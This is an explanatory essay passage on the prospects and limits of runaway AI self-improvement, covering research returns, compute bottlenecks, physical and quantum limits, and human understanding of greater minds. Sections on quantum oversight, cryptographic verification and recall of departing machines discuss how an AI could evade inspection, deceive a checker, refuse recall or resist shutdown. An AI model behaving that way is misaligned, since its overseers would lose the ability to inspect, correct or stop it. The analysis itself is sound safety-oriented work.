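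Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, compares the published estimates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). He reports that Eth and Davidson give a range of 1 to 4. A second Forethought paper has a central estimate of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Other researchers estimate 0.83 for computer chess and 1.89 for language models. Tadepalli's own estimate is 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. An r of 1.07 means that doubling research makes software about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly above the break-even point of 2. Only the estimate for language models has a range entirely above 1, with a lower bound of 1.07.

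Thorstad's best-known objection is that good ideas become harder to find. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Thorstad makes a similar point against Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* includes a model in which machine intelligence becomes infinite after 18 months. Bostrom assumed that computers had doubled in ability about every 18 months with roughly constant effort. But keeping up the growth in transistors per chip took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971.

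That is a good reply to Bostrom, but it does not show that r is below 1. If transistor counts doubled every two years, they doubled about 21 times over that period, while research effort doubled just over four times. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings in transistor counts, so r was around 5 even though ideas became much harder to find. The models already include this difficulty, as Thorstad notes of several earlier ones, so the outcome depends on how fast the difficulty grows compared with the workforce.

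The transistor figures do not answer another of Thorstad's objections, that transistors are not intelligence. The number of transistors rose 33 millionfold in fifty years, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in performance. This depends partly on the choice of scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so 400 extra points multiply a player's odds of winning by about ten, and a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. The choice of scale is a less convincing explanation for weather forecasts. Chalmers had already warned that an argument that succeeds on one measure of intelligence will almost certainly fail on another, such as the logarithm of the first.

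Thorstad argues mainly against growth that continues through many orders of magnitude, and he accepts that diminishing returns may not be a severe obstacle to smaller advances. Davidson and Houlden (2025) make a more modest claim in the second Forethought paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* Their model has four main inputs: the initial speed-up from automating research, the returns r, the distance to the limits of what software can achieve, which keep the result finite, and the losses when many researchers work in parallel. In Forethought's newsletter, Davidson put the probability at about 60% that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and at about 20% that it would compress more than ten years into the same period.

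In a post about the paper, they cite a rough estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a millionfold gain in software efficiency could turn 30,000 AI researchers of top human standard, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, into 30 million superhuman ones, each thinking 120 times as fast. They also call the model "extremely basic" and say they do not put much faith in the specific numbers. Replying to a reader's criticism, Davidson agreed that the distance to the limits is especially speculative and that the uncertainty about it is much wider than the paper's simulations allow. The 60% and 20% are best read as informed guesses that the model helped to organise.

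### Whether scarce computing power stops the loop

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. If the number of researchers soars and the number of chips stays fixed, most of them might be left waiting for experiments. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily extra thinking can replace computing power. When σ is above 1, choosing and designing experiments more cleverly can make up for a shortage of chips. When σ is below 1, the fixed number of chips limits research output, however many researchers there are. For example, if the two inputs have equal weight and σ is 0.5, an unlimited number of researchers working with the original chips would only double the output.

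In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated σ using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how the ratio of computing power to staff changed as the price of computing fell relative to wages. Their estimate was 2.58, which would make an intelligence explosion possible. It fell to −0.10 when they allowed for the possibility that useful experiments must be nearly as large as the most advanced models, which keep growing. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, adding researchers without adding experiments would produce no extra progress.

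Neither estimate deserves much confidence. There were only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to guess the figures for research computing. From a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024, they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much computing for research as for training. They warn that this assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong, because it implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed.

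Eth and Davidson had considered this obstacle, along with the months it takes to train a new model. In their summary of the paper, they replied that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so both could keep getting faster. This reply works if researchers can learn what they need from experiments of a fixed size, but not if experiments have to grow along with the largest models, because an algorithm that lets experiments use less compute also lets the company train a larger model with the same chips. Whitfill and Wu make this point in a footnote. The dispute therefore depends on whether the results of small experiments continue to hold in large models, which companies could test.

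Runaway self-improvement could still happen if the software loop stalled. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) describe slower loops in which AI also improves chip technology and eventually the whole chain of chip production. They expect a software explosion to concentrate power in one company or country, and an explosion that involves all of chip production to spread power across many. The slower kind would presumably give more people a chance to intervene, and more time to do it.

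Human labour could also be the bottleneck. Thorstad notes that if nine-tenths of a process can be sped up without limit and the last tenth cannot, the whole becomes at most ten times faster. That would stop an explosion, although doing ten years of research in one would still be an extraordinary change. In Tadepalli's model, the last tenth can shrink as AI learns to do more of the tasks. For progress to keep accelerating, AI has to take over tasks fast enough that people don't become the bottleneck (capability). A given stock of chips also has to do more and more work on those tasks (efficiency), because the chips are spread over more tasks as AI takes them over.

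Tadepalli estimates the returns on capability at 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22, and those on efficiency at the 1.07 given above. Both must exceed 1 for an explosion, and they did in 49% of 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges. Tadepalli states that this is not the probability of an explosion. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training, so the obstacle that Whitfill and Wu studied would be an additional constraint.

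Even an explosion in AI research might not extend to everything else. Chalmers distinguishes a self-amplifying ability, such as programming, from the abilities people care about, which will explode only if they are correlated with it. Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish narrow ability at improving algorithms from broad ability at economically useful work. Progress on algorithms could accelerate without the broader ability doing so if, for example, the data needed for other kinds of work were scarce. They also expect growth spurts, in which AI rapidly improves one part of the research process until another part limits further progress.

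By their own estimate, AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself. They multiply three quantities: the returns to research, which they put at 1; how much research output responds to more capable AI; and how much capability responds to better algorithms, which they put at 6.5. For progress to accelerate by itself, the product has to exceed 1, which happens if a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of overall AI ability, makes research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the current gain in productivity is 9% and rising.

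The returns of 1 come from an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year while research inputs also triple. But the same paper lists another estimate of tenfold a year. With that figure, and everything else unchanged, the threshold drops to about 7%, so the 9% would mean that self-sustaining acceleration had already begun. Tadepalli's result is just as sensitive to this rate. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. Learning the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while learning all five other inputs would remove only 24%. The rate at which software is becoming more efficient is therefore the number most worth measuring, according to these models, but it still has to be measured inside the AI companies.

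## What physics and new kinds of computer allow

The growth equations in the last section need a highest level, M, because every machine has finite matter and energy. Physicists can calculate upper limits on the speed and memory of any computer without knowing how to build it. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd calculated these limits for an "ultimate laptop" made of one kilogram of matter in a volume of one litre.

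Energy sets the speed. To flip a bit, a physical system has to move from one state to another that a measurement could reliably tell apart from the first, and quantum mechanics gives a minimum time for this:

Δt = πħ/2E

Here E is the average energy of the system and ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. More energy allows a faster flip. If the laptop's whole kilogram of mass went into computing, E would be mc^2, or about 9 × 10^16 joules, and the laptop could perform about 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. This total doesn't depend on the design. Splitting the energy among a thousand processors, for example, makes each one run a thousandth as fast.

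A system's entropy determines how much memory it can have. Entropy measures how many distinguishable states the system could be in, and a system with 2^m such states can store m bits. A kilogram of matter in a litre could store about 10^31 bits, each of which could flip roughly 10^19 times a second. The matter would be at nearly 600 million degrees, and the builder would need complete control over it. Lloyd did not guarantee that anyone would ever achieve this.

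Today's computers are far below this limit. In *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, Reilly and Lloyd (2025) estimate that all the world's electronic computers together perform about 10^21 operations a second. The limit for a single kilogram is about 5 × 10^29 times higher. If the world's total doubled every two years, it would take nearly 200 years to reach the one-kilogram limit. The estimate of the world's total is rough, but a thousandfold error would change the date by only 20 years.

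### Heat, and how to avoid most of it

Heat will constrain engineers long before Lloyd's speed limit does. In the early 1960s Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that a computer has to give off heat when it loses information. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. If the output is 0, the inputs could have been any of three pairs, and the gate no longer holds the information about which. That information has to go somewhere, usually into the random motion of molecules. Erasing one bit at temperature T releases at least k_B·T·ln 2 of energy, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. According to Reilly and Lloyd, a 5-nanometre transistor gives off about 10^-16 joules per operation, roughly 35,000 times that minimum.

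Landauer's minimum applies only to operations that lose information, so a computer can avoid it by using operations that lose none. A Toffoli gate, for example, has three inputs and flips the third only if the first two are both 1, so applying it twice restores the original bits. If the third input starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed that any computation can run on reversible steps like this one. The machine works out the answer, copies it, and then runs backwards to clear its working memory without erasing anything.

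Real devices make errors, however, and the 2025 paper includes the energy needed to correct them. If each operation goes wrong with a small probability ε, it adds about ε·log2(1/ε) bits of randomness, which the machine must erase using Landauer's minimum energy per bit. With one error in a billion operations, that is about 3 × 10^-8 bits per operation. The energy needed therefore never falls to zero, but it could be some 30 million times lower than the energy needed to erase a bit at every step.

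These limits are so high that they barely weaken the claim that machines could far surpass people. They are also limits on operations per second, and nobody knows how much intelligence a given number of operations can produce. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so human-level intelligence, at least, doesn't require anything close to the physical limits.

### What a quantum computer adds

A new kind of computer might bring machines closer to the physical limits on computation, or it might let them do things that ordinary computers cannot do at all. Quantum computers offer only the first possibility.

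A quantum computer can compute nothing that an ordinary computer could not, given enough time and memory. An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, but a set of n quantum bits, or qubits, can be in a combination of all 2^n possible settings at once (a superposition). Physicists describe this state with 2^n numbers called amplitudes, which an ordinary computer can store and update at each step. Problems that no ordinary computer can solve, such as deciding for every possible program whether it will ever stop, therefore remain unsolvable on a quantum computer. But simulating a quantum computer this way may take far more time and memory than anyone could have. Describing 300 qubits takes about 10^90 amplitudes, and the visible universe contains only about 10^80 atoms.

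Grover's search algorithm gives the most widely applicable quantum speedup. It moves amplitude towards the right answer a little at a time, and searches N possibilities in about √N steps. A 128-bit encryption key has 2^128 possible values, so the algorithm would find the right one in about 2^64 steps. At a billion steps a second, this would take 585 years, while trying every key at the same rate would take about 10^22 years. Bennett and three colleagues proved in 1997 that no quantum algorithm can do substantially better when the search has no structure to exploit.

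Quantum operations are slow, so this speedup helps only on very large searches. Suppose a large group of ordinary machines can test 10^15 possibilities a second and a quantum computer can perform 10,000 Grover steps a second. The ordinary machines finish first on any search with fewer than 10^22 possibilities, and at that size both take about four months. *Mind the gaps* (Eisert and Preskill, 2025) says the Grover speedup might eventually be valuable, but probably not for many decades.

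Much larger speedups exist for some special problems. The most famous is factoring large numbers, which would break much of today's encryption. Kammerlander, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) collected problems with good evidence of a speedup greater than Grover's in *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages*. Many come from number theory or from the simulation of molecules and materials. They advise researchers to start with a problem on this list and look for a use for it. Starting with an important practical problem seldom works, because quantum algorithms need a particular mathematical structure that most practical problems lack. An AI system could certainly use better simulations of materials, perhaps to design chips, but this would fall far short of a general improvement in its thinking.

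Quantum computers also need much better hardware. Eisert and Preskill reported that the best current machines can run fewer than 10,000 two-qubit operations before errors make the result unreliable, while a broadly useful machine might need about a trillion. Getting error rates low enough for long calculations might take around a thousand physical qubits for each protected ("logical") one, or about a million in total, compared with the hundreds in present machines.

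### Quantum machine learning

For runaway AI, the most important speedup would be in learning. In 2009 Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd published a quantum algorithm for solving very large systems of linear equations, and hundreds of proposals for faster machine learning followed. One offered an exponential speedup for recommendation systems, which predict what a customer will like. From 2018 onwards, researchers found that ordinary algorithms could match several of these proposals, as Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) describe in *The vast world of quantum advantage*.

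A simple case shows how this happened. Let x and y be two lists of a billion numbers, each scaled so that its squares add up to 1. Someone wants to know how similar the lists are, which means estimating the sum of x_i·y_i over all positions i. A quantum computer can do this quickly if it can load the lists quickly as quantum states. But suppose an ordinary computer has comparably convenient access to the data. It can pick a position i with probability x_i^2, write down y_i/x_i, and repeat. The average of what it writes down approaches

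Σ x_i^2 · (y_i/x_i) = Σ x_i·y_i

and the number of picks it needs depends on the precision required, whatever the length of the lists. Much of the apparent quantum advantage had come from the assumption about loading the data. Kammerlander and colleagues warn that the reverse problem is common too. If the data have no special structure, loading them can take so long that a real speedup disappears.

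Eisert and Preskill concluded that the potential for useful gains in machine learning "remains largely unknown". The strongest result since then is a proof about memory by Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues (2026), in *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data*. Their machine sees one sample of data at a time, processes it and discards it. Each sample slightly adjusts a quantum operation, which gradually comes to represent the whole dataset. To sort items into two classes using D features, the quantum computer's size needs to grow only as a power of log D. They proved that an ordinary machine of size D^0.99 cannot do the same job with a comparable number of samples. If the data keep changing while the rule behind them stays roughly the same, an ordinary machine of that size needs vastly more samples. The proof assumes only that quantum mechanics is correct, so a better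 ordinary algorithm cannot overturn it, as one overturned the claimed quantum advantage in recommendations.

An ordinary machine with enough memory can still do the original task, though, and memory is cheap. Zhao and colleagues tested the method on film reviews and on gene activity in single blood cells, using ordinary computers to simulate the quantum one. Fewer than 60 logical qubits matched the performance of ordinary methods that stored between ten thousand and a million times as many numbers. Even a million times as many is at most 60 million numbers, which fit in a phone's memory. The advantage would matter for datasets too large for anyone to store, and it would still require more logical qubits than engineers can make yet.

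Experiments on real quantum hardware have used less natural tasks. Huang, Broughton and colleagues (2025), in *Generative quantum advantage for classical and quantum problems*, used a 68-qubit processor to sample from models that ordinary computers can train but, as far as anyone knows, cannot run efficiently. The patterns in those models came from quantum circuits, so the experiment provides little evidence about learning from text or images.

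Companies report more practical gains, but on weaker evidence. According to Hindustan Times' *AI and quantum computers will be frenemies* (2026), the telecoms firm Telstra, an investor in the Australian company SQC, cut the training time of its AI models by 90% with SQC's quantum chips. The same article describes growing interest in quantum machines for their lower power use. This would help AI developers who are short of electricity, but it would not give them a new kind of intelligence.

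### Whether anyone could see inside

Quantum computing would make one part of oversight harder, namely inspecting a machine partway through a calculation. Engineers can pause an ordinary computer, copy every bit in it and let it carry on. The copy is complete, though they may not understand it, as is often the case with today's AI models. They could not do this with a quantum computer, because measuring the qubits partway through generally destroys the superposition on which the rest of the calculation depends, and quantum mechanics does not allow anyone to copy an unknown state beforehand.

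The measurement would also yield very little information. Holevo's bound, a theorem from 1973, implies that nobody can reliably retrieve more than n ordinary bits from n qubits. Someone who measures 300 qubits gets 300 bits, although the state has about 10^90 amplitudes. *When AI meets quantum information* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2026) points out that experimenters obtain only samples, from which they have to infer the state.

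Overseers could partly get round this by running the same program many times, stopping it at different stages, and building up statistics about what it does. They would usually have the program itself too, since a list of quantum operations is ordinary text. The method of Zhao and colleagues produces a compact ordinary model at the end, which people could inspect like any other. An AI system that kept what it had learned in a single quantum state would be harder to oversee, though no such system exists. Nobody, including its builders, could back it up or examine it without disturbing it.

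If a quantum computer factors a number, anyone can check the answer by multiplying the factors, but other answers are much harder to check. In *Updates!*, Aaronson discussed a Chinese experiment that sent 3,050 photons through an optical network and recorded where they came out, a task at which ordinary computers are very slow. The experiment's central problem, shared by every current experiment of this type, is that an ordinary computer would need exponential time to check the output directly.

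In 2018 the computer scientist Urmila Mahadev found a method by which an ordinary computer can check any efficient quantum computation by questioning the machine that performed it. The machine must prepare a quantum state that encodes a record of the whole computation. The checker sends it encrypted functions, and the machine's replies commit it to a particular state. The checker then chooses at random between testing that commitment and asking for a measurement of the state. Only the checker has the key that reveals which property each measurement is about, so the machine can't prepare a different false state to suit each property. A false record would fail some of the measurements, and repeating the process makes it very unlikely to go undetected.

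A checker can confirm a quantum computer's answer even if nobody can watch the computer work. The checker uses an interactive proof, an exchange of messages that relies on encryption. This establishes that the answer is correct but does not help anyone understand it. The method assumes that the quantum computer cannot break the encryption. Researchers believe this but have not proved it, and a machine that found a way to break the encryption could deceive the checker.

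### Brain-like and living computers

Brain-like chips imitate some features of the brain, such as keeping memory next to the circuits that use it. Their measured advantage is efficiency. In 2023 a team at IBM reported that its NorthPole chip could classify 25 times as many images per joule as a graphics processor made with comparable technology. But NorthPole runs the same kind of neural network as other hardware, and engineers can inspect the network in the same ways.

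Some researchers compute with living cells. In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues, mostly at the Australian company Cortical Labs, connected around 800,000 human or mouse neurons to a simplified version of the video game Pong. The cells showed signs of learning within five minutes, though they still played badly.

Reilly and Lloyd estimate that the chemical reactions in one human body perform between 10^20 and 10^22 operations a second on about 100 watts, roughly as many as all the world's electronic computers combined. They take this as a hint that computing could move beyond present digital designs. But they count every chemical bond that forms or breaks as the body copies DNA or digests food, and very few of these operations have anything to do with thought. The estimate is good evidence that chemistry can be very efficient, but much weaker evidence that anyone could use it to build a more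 intelligent machine. A machine made of living tissue would also lack two advantages that AI systems have over people, because nobody can copy a network of neurons in seconds and its signals travel at no more than about 120 metres a second.

### Limits that nobody has proved

Holevo's bound and the limit on quantum search are theorems, but many other supposed limits on algorithms, including the one Mahadev's method relies on, are conjectures that researchers accepted because nobody had found a way around them. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of its AI models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, one of the most widely used of these conjectures.

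The hypothesis is about a logic puzzle called 3SAT. A puzzle has n variables, each either true or false, and a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The problem is to decide whether any assignment meets all the conditions. Trying every assignment takes 2^n steps. Before October, the best methods took about 1.31^n steps, which is far fewer but still exponential. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that every method must take at least c^n steps for some constant c greater than 1. Researchers used the conjecture in hundreds of later papers to argue that other problems must be hard as well.

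According to Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, both new algorithms solve the puzzle in

2^(O(n · log log n / √log n))

steps. The exponent used to be a fixed fraction of n. Now it is a fraction that shrinks towards zero as n grows, so no constant c works. But the fraction shrinks very slowly. Even if the constant hidden in the O were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, the exponent would still be half of n when n reached 2^256.

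In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) calculated how large a puzzle would have to be before Anthropic's algorithm overtook the best older ones. The work, done with Anthropic's own models, also improved the algorithm, lowering the crossover from about 2^33,858 conditions to about 2^420 in a favourable case with as many conditions as variables. For puzzles in general, the crossover is still around 2^(8.6 billion) variables. The visible universe has only about 2^266 atoms, so nobody could write down a puzzle of either size. Majdoddin also found that no algorithm of the same basic design could be worth using on general puzzles with fewer than about 2^6000 variables.

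Most of the theory that depended on the hypothesis also survives. Brunner and colleagues showed that an older, weaker conjecture, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990, supports many of the same conclusions with only slightly smaller exponents. The new algorithms do not contradict this conjecture. Impagliazzo told AFP that he expected the present result to affect almost no one immediately and to pose no threat to security, though extensions of it might eventually require stronger encryption (*Shock, vindication, regret*, The Standard, 2026). Ryan Williams of MIT, who had publicly doubted the hypothesis for years, felt vindicated.

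The disproof therefore gave machines no new practical ability, but it weakens the argument that a superintelligence could not break a code or solve a planning problem because no efficient algorithm exists. That argument usually relies on a conjecture, and AI systems have now overturned one that its own proposers had believed for a quarter of a century. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) quoted OpenAI's view that the result "re-opens questions" about how quickly computers could perform such tasks. The older conjecture and the assumptions behind modern encryption may hold, but their safety margin is hard to judge if a machine is much better than people at finding algorithms.

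### Out of reach in the literal sense

A machine could also leave Earth. Suppose a probe departs at 99% of the speed of light, and people try to call it back ten years later. The probe is then 9.9 light years away, and a radio signal gains on it at only 1% of light speed, so the signal takes another 990 years to arrive. Because time passes more slowly on a fast-moving probe, its clock would then show about 141 years since departure. If it replied at once, people on Earth would receive the reply 1,990 years after the launch. If the probe travelled at 99.99% of light speed, the signal would need nearly 100,000 years to reach it.

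By the definition of a point of no return used earlier, the people who launched the probe would have lost control of it within a few months. A signal sent after six months would take nearly 50 years to arrive. Their distant descendants would not have lost it in the same sense, since the signal does arrive, and they could hope that the probe still obeyed. In a universe that was not expanding, a signal would always catch up with a probe that coasted at less than the speed of light. (A probe that never stopped accelerating could stay ahead of a late signal forever, but it would need unlimited fuel.)

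Only the expansion of the universe makes it strictly impossible to recall a departing machine. The expansion is speeding up, so a signal sent from Earth today will never reach a galaxy that is now more than about 16 billion light years away. This limit is called the cosmic event horizon. The expansion would eventually carry a probe that left today at 99% of light speed across it. On the standard model of cosmology, though, any signal sent during the next two billion years or so would still reach the probe, so the limit comes too late to affect any decision people face now. If a departing machine were beyond recall in practice, the reason would be the signal delay or the machine's refusal to turn round.

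If machines elsewhere had already grown to enormous size, astronomers might see their waste heat. A computer that used most of a star's light would have to give off that energy as infrared radiation. In 2015 Roger Griffith, Jason Wright and colleagues reported that none of about 100,000 galaxies in images from NASA's WISE satellite was turning more than 85% of its starlight into waste heat. In 2024 Matías Suazo and colleagues searched about five million stars in our own galaxy and found seven with infrared light that they could not easily explain. Other astronomers soon noticed radio sources close to three of the seven, which suggests that dusty galaxies in the background are producing the extra infrared.

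These searches can detect only machines that use a large share of the power of a star or galaxy. They would miss a machine that ran on a few power stations, though that much power could be enough for it to escape human control on one planet. Efficient reversible computers would need less power for the same work, so they might also be harder to find. The searches should find nothing if no machines on this scale exist, or if Smart's transcension hypothesis is right and the machines turn inward. Even if a search detected a machine's heat, that alone would not show whether its builders could still switch it off.

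## Arguments over whether people could understand a far greater mind

Physics leaves room for machines to far surpass human intelligence, but whether people could follow what such machines do is a separate question. People might be unable to predict what a greater mind will do next, to check whether its results are correct, or to understand why they are correct. They can fail at one of these and succeed at another, as chess programs show.

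Nobody can predict every move of a much better chess player, because anyone who could would play just as well by making those moves. But Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, points out that people can still predict the result. The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did not know where it would move, but they knew that it would try to win and that it was good at winning.

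The article illustrates this with an imaginary second player, RandomBlue. Before each move, an observer assigns a probability to every move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities. The observer is equally unsure of both players' next moves, but expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a surprising move, it has probably found something the observer missed, whereas a surprising move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder. The observer's confidence about the result therefore comes from knowing Deep Blue's goal and how good it is at achieving it.

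Deep Blue's programmers gave it its goal, but today's developers train their systems and can't simply look up what those systems will pursue. Arbital suggests that people could still work out a little. Someone who found an alien machine full of superconducting cables could guess that it moved energy around efficiently, without knowing what the energy was for.

People can check a result without understanding it. If a chess program finds a checkmate in three moves, a patient beginner can confirm it by going through every possible reply, but may still have no idea what made the position winning or how to use the same idea in another game. Similarly, a proof that only a computer has checked may leave people with no idea why the theorem is true. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, count a result as understood when people can explain it, challenge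 it and build on it without the machine. They also allow a community to share this understanding, so a thousand specialists might together understand a result that no one person could.

### The case that people can explain anything

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, thinks no mind could be permanently beyond human understanding. In his view, people are universal explainers, meaning they can understand anything that any being can understand.

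The argument starts from universal computation. A machine with a small, fixed memory can't tell whether the brackets in a very long formula balance, because it loses count. With unlimited paper to write on, a fairly simple machine can imitate any known kind of computer, just as an ordinary computer can imitate a quantum one. Alan Turing described such a universal machine in 1936. In Patel's *David Deutsch*, a podcast interview, Deutsch went from there to universal explanation roughly as follows:

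1. A human brain can run any program that any computer can run, given enough time and memory.
2. So the only limits that brain hardware puts on thought are limits of speed and memory.
3. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.
4. If some concept needed a special organ, that organ would itself be a kind of computer, exchanging signals with the rest of the brain. An artificial device could send the same signals.
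5. So people, suitably equipped, can reach any explanation that another being can reach.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made a more limited version of this argument in *The Singularity Is Far*. He could not accept that future AIs would be as incomprehensible to people as people are to dogs, because every machine above a certain threshold of computing power can simulate every other, though some are much slower. People could therefore follow a mind that worked 10,000 times faster than theirs, but only in "extreme slow motion". One day of its thinking would take about 27 years to replay.

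Time and memory are the obvious difficulty. A single advanced AI chip performs roughly 10^15 operations a second. A person working through one second of its activity with pencil and paper, at one operation a second, would need about 32 million years. Deutsch's answer is the third step, in which people add hardware to themselves, but the interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, doubted that anyone could expand the brain's speed and memory so easily. Nobody has the technology yet. If superintelligent machines arrive first, people might need the upgrade to keep control when only the machines know how to build it.

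A deeper objection is that someone can run the steps of a program without understanding it. The philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and following written rules for manipulating Chinese characters. The replies might be perfect, but the person understands none of them. Some philosophers answer that the whole room, including the rule book, understands Chinese. That wouldn't help a person who wanted to know what a machine was thinking, because the person is only one part of the room.

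Deutsch told Patel that someone could probably give an ape a fully human intellect by making intricate changes to its neurons, in effect transferring a program from a human mind. If so, an ape's brain is already a good enough computer and lacks only the right program. The first four steps then apply to apes almost as well as to people, so they can't be what makes people universal explainers. The argument depends on whether the human program is the last one anybody needs, or only a better one than the ape's.

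Deutsch believes it is the last one, because the ability to create explanations does not come in degrees. Patel gave the counterexample of a cat that works out how to open a door by jumping onto the handle, which looks like limited creativity. If creativity can be limited in cats, it might also be limited in humans, at a higher level. Deutsch replied that the cat is running a sophisticated inherited program, which can cope with situations no cat has met before but can't produce an explanation or a story. Patel also asked why, if everybody is a universal explainer, more than a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level of a national literacy survey. Deutsch attributed this to what those people had learned and wanted to learn, not to their brains.

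The replies are consistent, but they make the theory hard to test, because any failure to understand can be put down to a lack of time, memory, education or interest. The replies also weaken the theory's practical implications, since a person who could understand a machine only after a different upbringing and a brain upgrade does not understand it now.

### Chimpanzees and closed minds

The astrophysicist Martin Rees has suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. In 1989 the philosopher Colin McGinn named this kind of limit "cognitive closure". He defined a mind as cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property. People may be closed to things that another kind of mind would find easy, as monkeys may be to things that people find easy.

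McGinn thought that people had already met something they could never understand, the connection between consciousness and the brain. People learn about consciousness by looking inwards and about the brain through their senses, and neither source shows them anything of the other's subject. He concluded that neither could ever supply the concept that connects the two. The connection would still be an ordinary part of nature, with an explanation that people happen to be unable to reach.

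Deutsch replied to Rees that if chimpanzees fail to understand only because they lack speed and memory, people can overcome their own limits in both with computers. If the problem is something else, he argued, Rees is claiming that part of the world has no explanation, and anyone who believes that might as well believe in the supernatural.

The second half of the dilemma doesn't work against McGinn, who says that the explanation exists and that some other mind might have it, even if people can't. A better reply for Deutsch is that the chimpanzee is a poor comparison. As far as anyone can tell, chimpanzees don't have theories at all, while people have explained many things that were no use to their ancestors. The gap between chimpanzees and people is therefore not good evidence of a similar gap between people and a greater mind.

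Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* agrees with Rees, on the grounds that natural selection shaped human brains for reproducing and not for understanding black holes. This is a reason to expect some limit to human understanding, but it does little to locate that limit, since people already understand quite a lot about black holes. The article also cites quantum mechanics, which physicists accept because it predicts experiments with extraordinary accuracy, even though most of them can't make sense of it. Deutsch thinks it makes perfect sense if one accepts that there are many universes, but the article says very few other physicists find that interpretation compelling. Whether or not he is right, physicists have predicted and checked results for a century without agreeing on why they hold.

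Past successes can't settle the matter, because they include only things people were able to understand, and people can't list the concepts they are unable to form. For the same reason, as davidmanheim objected in an online discussion, the claim that people could understand a superintelligence's inventions if someone taught them assumes its conclusion. People might notice symptoms of a limit, such as a machine whose results kept passing every check while generations of specialists failed to explain them. But they couldn't tell whether the explanation was impossible for them or only very hard.

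### Concepts that only a machine has

Researchers who study the insides of AI systems have turned the dispute into a question about particular machines. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) define a machine's unfamiliar concepts as those in the set it can understand (C_M) but not in the set a person can understand (C_H). A person could learn some of these with effort and a good teacher. The rest are alien concepts, which matter to the machine's computation but which nobody can translate into human terms.

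If a machine relies heavily on alien concepts, people will fail to understand it. The field therefore depends on a conjecture that Ayonrinde and Jaburi call explanatory optimism. In its strong form, people can understand everything important to the behaviour of any intelligence in some broad class, given enough time, good explanations and tools such as external memory. In its weak form, they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite Deutsch, who holds a similar view, but they present the conjecture as an open problem and do not argue that it is true. They also leave others to define the class of intelligences it covers.

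The weak form would be enough for much scientific work, but perhaps not for keeping control of a machine. Suppose researchers could explain 99% of an AI system's behaviour, but the remaining 1% included what it does when someone tries to switch it off. The weak form would be true of that system, but its overseers would still not understand the behaviour they most needed to understand.

A small network described in *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) shows that understanding a machine depends heavily on the concepts researchers already have. Researchers trained the network on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round as they do on a clock, so that 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour dial. They found that it turned each number into an angle on a circle and each addition into a rotation, using trigonometric formulas that nobody had taught it. They could decode the network because they recognised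 this mathematics, but someone who had never heard of trigonometry would have found it alien.

This supports explanatory optimism, since a machine that developed its own method arrived at ideas that people already had. But researchers are much more likely to find ideas they can recognise. In September 2026 Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues argued in *Xeno-Interpretability* that this bias affects the whole field. Researchers usually start with a human concept, such as truth or refusal, and search the machine for something that matches it. If they find mostly familiar concepts, that may be because they looked for nothing else.

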